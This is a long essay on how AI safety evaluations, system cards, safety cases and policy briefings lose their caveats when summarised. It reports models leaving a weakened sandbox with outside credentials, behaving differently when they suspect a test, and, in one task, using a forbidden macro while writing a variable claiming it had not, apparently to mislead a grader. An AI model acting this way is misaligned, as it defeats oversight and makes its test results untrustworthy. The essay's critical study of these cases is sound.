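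The two percentages come from different tests, so they shouldn't simply be combined. But a hypothetical case shows how little we can learn from an overall rate. Suppose the model had also suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 sandbox scenarios, leaving 40 in which it suspected nothing. It broke out in 31 scenarios overall, so its breakout rate in those 40 could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 31 were among them, to 78%, if all were.

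Such an extreme split is unlikely, but it is consistent with the overall 3.1%. A company that plans to run the model unattended cares most about the 40 scenarios, since the model will have less reason to suspect a test in ordinary work. Anthropic could help by reporting those scenarios separately. Even then, the model might have suspected a test without mentioning it. The weakened sandbox, however, could make the risk look higher than it is, because a properly secured one would presumably be harder to leave.

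The drop from 39% to 3.1% may have occurred because Mythos 5.2 respects boundaries better than Mythos 5 did, because it is better at recognising tests, or both. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose that developers restrict their claims when a model may behave differently in tests. They define the differential as

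ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

where *P*ₜ is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and *P*ᵤ is the rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of about −20 points, the rate in use is about 25%. The test appeared to support the claim, but the claim is false.

An average that mixes results from testing and use does not show how often a model misbehaves in each, however many results it includes. One model might misbehave in every test and never in use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of results from testing and use, both models would average 50%.

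How much of a claim survives depends on what it asserts and what the developer knows about the differential.

| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| "The model can leave the sandbox" | The claim itself, for the conditions tested |
| "It leaves the sandbox 3% of the time" | At most a rough range for ordinary use, if the direction or size of the differential is known |
| "It leaves the sandbox less than 10% of the time" | Only a claim about tests, if they suppress the behaviour enough to hide a rate above 10% |
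| Any claim about ordinary use when nobody can estimate the differential | A provisional claim, with a list of the evidence that would settle it |

Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones when a model may have recognised the tests. Even if Mythos 5 recognised every test, the 39% result still shows that it could use outside credentials or files. The 3.1% result supports a much weaker conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

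Auditors estimate the differential by repeating the test tasks in settings that resemble ordinary work. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking whether people can tell the two settings apart, but acknowledge that a model may notice clues that people miss. Some tests have no ordinary counterpart. An auditor who applied the rules strictly might have to mark a large share of current safety claims as undetermined. That would be honest, but an official deciding which claims to worry about would still need to know how serious the behaviour is and which safeguards would catch it.

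Even so, the proposal leads to better sentences. "Mythos 5.2 rarely leaves its sandbox" could become:

In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios. The model often identifies its situation as a possible test, and we do not know how often it would use outside credentials or files in ordinary work.

### Longer cards, standard fields and trading cards

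Longer cards help critics, who need the records to ask good questions, more than they help customers. Campsie and colleagues point out that Mowshowitz has written book-length analyses of individual cards to reconstruct their evidence and caveats. If a card, which is already a summary, needs that much explanation, most readers will depend on a shorter account of the analysis.

Standard fields would make facts easier to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their collection of cards, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They propose 20 to 30 fields that developers should fill in for every important model, including its intended use, known risks and the exact names of the tests. Fields work well for facts such as the harness and the number of tries, but less well for the argument that a score implies safety, because a developer can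 fill in a field called "Safety conclusion" without giving any reasons.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards add an interpretation to the original documents without changing them. A website combines information about models, tests and individual runs, and displays four signals: whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers can see which settings are missing. The default view for officials and other non-specialists uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

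This is probably the most useful of the remedies for someone comparing published scores, because it puts the warning next to the number. But 96.5% of the results lack at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test, so the warning appears on almost every score and does little to help a reader choose between models. The signals also describe the documentation, not the quality of the test, so a perfectly documented score can still come from a test that is irrelevant to the reader's decision. And the website doesn't account for chance when it flags scores that differ by more than 5%, so some of the flagged differences on small tests may be random.

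Campsie and colleagues went furthest in shortening the cards, trying to fit the most useful parts of hundreds of pages onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Their cards simplify documents that are already simplifications, so any condition missing from a developer's card will be missing from theirs too. A small card can help someone pick three models to examine more closely, which is low-risk because the choice can be reversed. It is not a sound basis for deciding whether a model can safely run unattended.

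Some conditions fit on even the smallest card. "ARC-AGI-3: 100% with OpenAI's features, 70.3% with the standard setup" takes one line and would prevent the false comparison with Fable. The sandbox result needs at least two sentences. If a card has no room for them, its writer should leave out the 3.1% and cite the system card page that reports it.

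## Safety cases and their summaries

A system card can report that a model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios and leave readers to decide whether that is rare enough. The writer of a safety case has to argue that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. She divides this top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the top claim. She also lists her assumptions.

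### A hospital's message sorter

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort its patients' messages. Messages marked urgent go straight to a doctor, and the rest wait for a nurse. The main danger is that the sorter marks an emergency as routine and nobody reads it in time. The hospital's top claim is that, for adults who write in English, the sorter will leave at most one emergency a year waiting for more than four hours. This claim has five sub-claims.

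1. The hospital receives at most 2,000 emergency messages a year. Last year it received 1,600.
2. The sorter marks at most 1% of emergencies as routine. In a test it did so with 4 of 1,000 past emergencies, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.
3. Nurses read at least 95% of routine messages within four hours. The hospital timed them for a month.
4. Nurses read wrongly marked emergencies as promptly as other routine messages. The hospital has no data on this.
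5. The vendor will not change the sorter without warning. The contract forbids it.

The argument connects them by multiplication: 2,000 × 1% × 5% = 1. It assumes that this year's messages and workload will resemble last year's.

An executive might reduce all this to "The risk from the message sorter is low." That could be true of this hospital and still mislead most people who read it. At a clinic where nobody opens routine messages until the next morning, the same sorter could leave 20 emergencies a year waiting overnight. A children's hospital would not learn that the tests covered only adults. Even the first hospital's board could not tell that one sub-claim has no data behind it, or that nobody knows how the system would perform in a severe flu season.

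### Five steps at 95%

Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each sub-claim. If the five are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

There is therefore a 23% chance that at least one of the five claims is false, although a reader who saw "95%" five times would probably expect the whole argument to be about 95% reliable. The 23% is not the probability that a patient comes to harm, because a claim can be false without harming anyone. If the vendor breaks the contract and changes the sorter, for instance, the new version might be better.

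The sub-claims are not independent, however. A severe flu season could bring more emergencies, unfamiliar messages and overworked nurses, which could make the first four fail together. If the 5% doubt about each of those four is just the chance of a severe flu season, they all hold or all fail together. The probability that all four hold is then 95%, and including the vendor's promise lowers it to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Multiplying all five figures counted the same doubt four times, so the result was too pessimistic.

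The 77% figure can also be too optimistic. The hospital may have assumed an ordinary winter when it estimated each 95%. If there is a one in five chance of a severe flu season, and the argument fails in such a season, the probability that it holds is 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62%. The same five figures could therefore mean an overall probability of 90% or 62%, and a reader can't tell which unless the writer names the shared assumption and says whether the figures already allow for it.

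If they do allow for every doubt, the probability that all five hold is between 75% and 95%. It would be 95% if they always failed together, and 75% if no two ever failed together, because the five doubts of 5% would then add up to 25%. A cautious writer can quote the 75% as a minimum without assuming anything about independence.

Many people who write about safety cases refuse to multiply such numbers. Nobody measured the 95% for how promptly nurses read wrongly marked emergencies, so it is somebody's opinion expressed as a percentage. The result also depends on how the writer divides the argument. If she merges two sub-claims into one and calls that 95% too, the total rises from 77% to 81%, though she has learned nothing new about the hospital. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and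 showed that they could give implausible results. I think no such figure should go into a summary as a measured probability. The arithmetic is still useful for checking whether a claim is too strong, since five steps at 95% can't support a conclusion at 99%.

### The Nimrod and the hazards left open

Older industries learned that a safety case can look complete even when its writers have barely examined the danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before.

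In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over thirty years was safe. When BAE presented its part of the work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". According to Haddon-Cave, BAE did not tell its customer how many. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

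In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. For the hospital, that would mean searching last year's records for emergencies that a nurse had overlooked, as well as timing how fast nurses work in an ordinary month.

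Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby tried to build this search into the safety case. Their method, Assurance 2.0, set out in a 2020 manifesto, requires the writer to record defeaters in the argument. The writer must then refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They also want evidence that would have looked different if the claim were false. A month of timings in June would fail that test as evidence about winter, because nurses would probably be quick in June whether or not the claim about winter was true.

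This answers much of Leveson's criticism, though the people who record the doubts may still want the system approved, and can fill the record with doubts that are easy to resolve. Recording doubts is also not enough on its own. The Nimrod's engineers labelled a large share of the hazards as unresolved, but this did no good because the people who signed off the work did not know how often the label appeared.

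### When a reviewer accepts the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things in AI to a published safety case, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. One threat they cover is AI models automating research and development, which could bring dangerous technology sooner. The newest review of this part is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

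The risk can be low even if the models have crossed a warning threshold, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But an official who reads only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have no reason to hurry. If she knew that the models may already have crossed the threshold, she might well ask for the next review sooner.

METR explained more of its reasoning in the previous round. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D. METR accepted that conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

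The disputed step was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about their use of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), the conclusion rested mainly on this survey, which had 16 respondents. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated responses to such surveys. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of staff could have thought otherwise (at 95% confidence, if the 16 were a random sample). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Using 15 answers raises the 17% only to 18%, but readers could not have found the error from the summary.

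METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might speed research up substantially well before that.

METR accepted "very low" because of evidence that arrived after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those domains. The summary "An independent reviewer confirmed Anthropic's finding" would be true, but it would lead most readers to trust the survey. They might then trust the next survey too, when there might be no later evidence to make up for its faults.

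METR's updated review took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR still objected to the survey and to the omission of a possible partial speed-up. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research. For the autumn review, METR examined extensive private data and directly assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, instead of only reading a survey.

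### How several modest claims become "low"

The August report also covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". That one word summarizes a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report's contents list shows eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations, spanning nearly 60 pages before the appendix.

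One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not discovered. Another is that, if a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, these phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the misalignment were only "somewhat unlikely" to exist, say 30%, the result would be 12%, so this part of the rating depends heavily on the words "very unlikely".

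Anthropic supports those words with four sub-claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and its alignment tests. Each sub-claim is more modest than the claim they support. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Several modest findings can support a strong one only if they could go wrong for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the four. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disputed how sensitive the alignment tests were.

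A single rating can also draw attention away from the rest of a report. The Next Web argues that most press coverage led with the rating's change from "very low" to "low" and missed the most serious item, a long lapse in the use of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, reported in a different section.

The phrase "independently reviewed" also needs explanation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The November review of automated R&D drew on far more private evidence. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for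 this work, but developers give it access to models and free use of them.

### A minimum summary

A summary of a safety case should state at least the claim and its scope, the step in the argument that the claim depends on most, the strongest unanswered doubt, and what would make the developer withdraw the claim.

To find the step the conclusion depends on most, the writer can suppose that each step is wrong by a plausible amount and see how much the conclusion changes. The results for the hospital might look like this.

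| What turns out to be wrong | Example | Emergencies a year that wait over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emergencies | 3,000, not 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Share marked as routine | 2%, not 1% | 2 |
| Routine messages read in time | 85%, not 95% | 3 |
| The vendor's promise | A new version marks 5% as routine | 5 |
| Nurses read wrongly marked emergencies as promptly as other messages | They read half of them late | 10 |

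The nurses' handling of wrongly marked emergencies matters most, and it is also the only sub-claim without data. This isn't far-fetched, because a message that confuses the sorter may confuse a tired nurse too. The hospital could write:

For adults who write in English, we expect the sorter to leave at most one emergency a year waiting more than four hours. This depends mainly on nurses reading wrongly marked emergencies as promptly as other messages, which we have not measured. We do not know how the system would perform in a severe flu season. We will stop using it if two emergencies wait that long within three months.

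If the claim is true, two such delays would occur by chance in fewer than 3% of three-month periods, so the hospital would rarely stop using a good system by mistake. A condition such as "if serious concerns arise" would let the hospital decide afterwards what counted as serious.

Conclusions about AI especially need an expiry condition because the systems change quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. When METR published its November review, the models it described were already 16 weeks old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought even the one month between the report's cut-off date and its publication was quite a while at the current pace.

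### Secrets and short summaries

The hospital can publish all four parts, but an AI developer may have good reasons not to. Anthropic (2025) removed text from its pilot report if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if the text was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing it. Anthropic showed METR the removed text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

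The redactions were much heavier in the autumn of 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive when the risk being assessed is faster AI development, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's competitive interests. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

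Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement, and a summary should make that clear. For example:

METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low for the models of 15 July 2026, but it thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This takes three sentences and reveals nothing confidential. It still lacks a withdrawal condition, which Anthropic could supply without disclosing its research methods.

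The strongest doubt is harder to publish because describing a weakness precisely could help someone exploit it. The developer can name the affected claim without describing the weakness, and give the details to people who can act on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also caution that only the highest of their four audit levels could rule out significant deception by the developer, and nobody can yet audit at that level.

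A four-sentence summary can't convey an argument with eight claims, and a developer that may mention only one doubt will be tempted to choose a mild one. The reviewer should therefore choose the doubt, after reading the full case. If the developer and reviewer disagree about which doubt is strongest, the summary can include both by adding a sentence. Even when there is no space left, the summary should state the scope of a claim in the same sentence as the claim.

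## Policy briefings and what their readers conclude

Civil servants who write policy briefings rarely have time to read a sixty-page risk argument or a technical paper. They often work from a company's announcement or a press report, so the briefing is a summary of a summary. Each writer can drop a qualification, and the next can restore it only by reading the original.

### A forbidden macro in three accounts

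In one training task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which automate a series of steps. The code shows that the model used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True".

The model's motive is harder to establish. Researchers looked for it with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "suggest" the model was reasoning about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it. They also call confabulation a key limitation of the tool, so the descriptions are only tentative evidence of a motive.

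Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the tool to the public under the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and said the descriptions "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* described the variable as "a deliberate attempt to deceive the suspected grader". Its headline said that models are "faking their own reasoning traces", but in this case the model's written reasoning simply didn't mention a grader.

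| Account | The motive | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The descriptions "suggest" it | |
| Anthropic | The descriptions "revealed" it | That it is a hypothesis |
| The Decoder | "A deliberate attempt to deceive" | The difference between the tool's description and the model's intention |
| A careless briefing | "AI models plan to deceive their examiners" | That this was one model in one task |

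There were exceptions to this order. Anthropic acknowledged near the end of its announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, but wrote only that they "sometimes" invent details. The Decoder reported that the descriptions were right about general topics around 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. A reader who finished that article would know more about the tool's reliability than one who read only the announcement.

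The announcement also left out a warning about percentages. Anthropic wrote that the descriptions indicate Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in a popular coding test. The figure includes any problem for which at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, a threshold Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary. They recommend using such percentages only to compare one evaluation with another.

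In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld worry about a regulator who has read that these autoencoders reveal a model's "true thoughts". She might treat a description as the model's confession and punish its developer, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

The second mistake is probably the more dangerous. Anthropic reported that its tool "succeeded" in a game where an auditor had to find a model's hidden motive. The auditor found it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the tool. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that the auditor finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is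 still

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

A fair briefing on the forbidden macro would start with what the code shows:

Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros and wrote in its code that it had not used one. An experimental tool suggests that the model meant to mislead the grader, but the tool often gets details wrong.

### What a "week of work" measures

METR's chart of AI progress has reached many policy readers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, it also fed into AI 2027, a forecast whose audience includes the Vice President of the United States.

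The chart shows each model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to find it.

1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer.
3. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

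METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year.

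Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate. If the week is METR's usual 50% horizon, the model fails at about half of such tasks. The headline could also make readers think the model works alone for a week. METR explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The success rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to delegate work. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

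1 / (1 + (*t*/40)^0.8)

The 0.8 is an illustrative value that sets how steeply success falls. The longest task the model can do then depends on how reliable the model has to be.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours |
| 98% | 18 minutes |

One of the chart's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more (METR (2026)). He also warns that nobody can measure horizons at 99% reliability without a much larger and better set of tasks. The 18-minute figure is therefore not a forecast, but it shows how little a one-week horizon at 50% reliability implies about unattended work.

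He also clarifies that horizons vary with the kind of task and that the estimates are imprecise. Horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in a March note it described the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks.

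The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92. A government can use the trend to decide how soon to prepare, but would be unwise to write a law that applies to models with horizons above 40 hours.

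The trend in AI time horizons also needs careful reading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the chart's author puts the long-run trend at six to seven months. The shorter doubling time implies eightfold growth in a year, rather than three- or fourfold. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

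An employment minister should also know that the same models do worse when success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

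A minister responsible for cybersecurity has less reason to be reassured, because an attacker can try again after a failure. Retrying helps only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Both ministers could use this version:

The best AI models succeed about half the time at well-defined technical tasks that take an expert around a week. The length of the tasks they can complete at this success rate is doubling every few months. They are less capable when the work depends on judgement.

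### "It only predicts the next word"

Some briefings explain language models with a slogan instead of a chart. "It only predicts the next word" is partly true. In the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is

−log *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty smaller. When the model later answers a question, it still produces one token at a time.

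The word "only" is wrong even about training, because developers later train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a program that passes its tests. Newsroom America credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

A more serious mistake is to infer from the slogan what a model cannot do. Training rewards only good prediction, but some things are hard to predict without calculating them. Suppose the text reads "4,817 × 263 =" and the model has never seen this problem. If each digit is one token and the model guesses at random, its penalty is about 2.3 per digit. To bring the penalty reliably close to zero on new problems, it has to work out the answers, such as 1,266,871 here.

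A model that produces one token at a time can still plan, just as a chess player who makes one move at a time can think ahead. In one poem, Claude represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line.

The slogan could mislead a minister deciding whether developers must test their models for hacking skills, because predicting words sounds harmless. But a model connected to a computer can write commands that the computer carries out. Finding out whether those commands can break into a bank requires tests, because knowing how the model was trained is not enough. Evidence that a model plans also does not show that it is reliable or that it understands the world as people do.

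The true part of the slogan is still useful for explaining why models sometimes write fluent falsehoods, since the first stage of training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. A briefing could put it this way:

The model writes its answers one piece of a word at a time. It learned first by predicting text and then by practising tasks with feedback. We need tests to find out what it can do.

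### Two statements from Google DeepMind

A briefing writer sometimes has two statements from the same company that seem to conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

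In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported this under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The statements in the October report and the interview could both be true, even though an official who read only the report might see no reason to hurry and one who read only the interview might think AI progress had begun to accelerate out of control. For example, suppose the index rises by 10 points a year, as it did before the company used AI for research. If the easy improvements have run out and progress would otherwise have slowed to 7 points, AI now supplies 3 of the 10, which is a major contribution even though progress is no faster than before. The two statements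 also came several weeks apart, and a company can release models more often without their abilities improving any faster.

A two-sentence briefing could read:

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November its chief said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if progress would have slowed without that help.

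The second sentence is only a possible reconciliation. To find out whether it is right, an official would have to ask Google DeepMind how fast the index would have risen without AI. She also shouldn't apply the answer to other developers. At Anthropic, AI might be doubling the pace of progress, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's redacted assessment.

### How readers misread accurate summaries

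A briefing can be accurate and still mislead if readers understand its words differently from the writer. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from its reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. For "very likely", people typically answered around 70%.

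A minister who would pay for flood defences once the probability reached 80% would therefore build them if she understood the panel correctly, but not if she read the phrase as most people did. Giving readers the panel's definitions isn't enough, because in an earlier experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) people misjudged the phrases even with the definitions available. In the larger study, putting the numbers in the sentence helped, as in "very likely (more than 90%)". The writer of an AI risk briefing can do the same with "very unlikely" if the developer has defined the phrase.

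Writers who use a language model to draft a briefing should check whether it has overgeneralised the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Some models overgeneralised in up to 73% of cases, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective". The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in human experts'. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. Newer models may do better. Writers can find this error quickly by comparing the tense and subject of each claim with the original.

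Clear writing can encourage misreading. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a medical prediction. One was a picture of how the prediction would change with two of the patient's measurements. Participants then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. For the picture, 85% correctly judged a statement about what it showed, compared with 50% for a description of the model's structure. But the picture was also one of the two kinds of explanation that people most readily over-interpreted, for instance by concluding that the two measurements were the most important. Participants who misread an explanation in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

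People also overrate their understanding before anyone tests it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out how the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the capitals of countries. Similarly, an official may notice that she doesn't know a failure rate, but not that she can't explain what a time horizon is.

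Readers' trust is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants should get bail, and showed law students different explanations of it. Participants were almost ten times as likely to trust the model when the explanation mentioned only acceptable factors, such as earlier failures to appear in court, as when it mentioned race and gender.

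In the route experiment by Masters and colleagues, 88% of participants changed their route at least once on an agent's advice. At the end, they could choose an agent to install in their own car, or none. The two agents that had misled people most often were also the most popular. 40% of participants chose the one that gave people too much true but irrelevant detail, and 38% chose the one that compared its route only with slower ones. Only 12% chose no agent.

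### A test with five readers

It is better to ask colleagues what they would do after reading a draft, and to compare their answers with those of people who have seen the full evidence, than to ask whether the draft is clear or convincing. A writer learns little from that second question.

1. Write down the decision the briefing is for, and find ten people who resemble its readers and had no part in writing it.
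2. Give five of them only the draft. Give the other five the full evidence, enough time to read it and someone who can answer technical questions.
3. Ask everyone separately, "What would you decide?" and "What would change your mind?"
4. Add one or two statements that the draft does not settle, and ask whether they are true, false or impossible to infer, as Xuan and colleagues did.
5. Where the groups differ, find the missing or misread sentence, revise it and try the new draft on new readers.

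Suppose a welfare agency is deciding whether to let an AI agent process benefit claims without supervision. Each claim takes a caseworker an hour. The draft briefing contains the sentence "AI can now finish a week's worth of human work." Four of the five people who read it would approve the plan, but none of the five who saw the full evidence would.

The answers to the second question help explain why. One of the four who approved the plan says she would change her mind if the agent got one claim in twenty wrong. On the illustrative curve for a 40-hour horizon, the agent would fail about that often on one-hour tasks, even if benefit claims were as well defined as METR's software tasks. The writer now knows that the sentence has to include the success rate. Asking readers to judge a statement such as "The agent can work alone for a week" would probably reveal the other misunderstanding, since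 the draft gives them no basis for doing so.

Five readers are enough to find a common misreading but can easily miss a rarer one.

| Share of all readers who would misread the draft | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 10% | 41% |

If none of the five misreads the draft, up to 45% of all readers could still misread it (at 95% confidence, if the five are a random sample). To show that the share is below 10%, the writer would need 29 readers in a row who don't misread it. Comparisons between the groups are just as rough. A difference as large as four misreadings in one group and none in the other would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, but three against one could easily be luck. The test can give a writer good reason to change a draft, but it can't show that few readers will misread it or which of two fairly good versions is better.

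The two groups may reach different decisions even if the draft is not at fault. Two officials who agree that the agent gets one claim in twenty wrong may disagree about whether that is acceptable. If the five readers of the full evidence disagree among themselves, the writer should look at their reasons before changing the draft. If the evidence is wrong, both groups may agree on a bad decision.

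The wrong readers can also make the test unreliable. People who won't bear the consequences of a decision may approve it more readily than a minister would. Colleagues who discussed the draft with the writer are even worse test readers, because they already know that the model fails half the time and will read that into the sentence.
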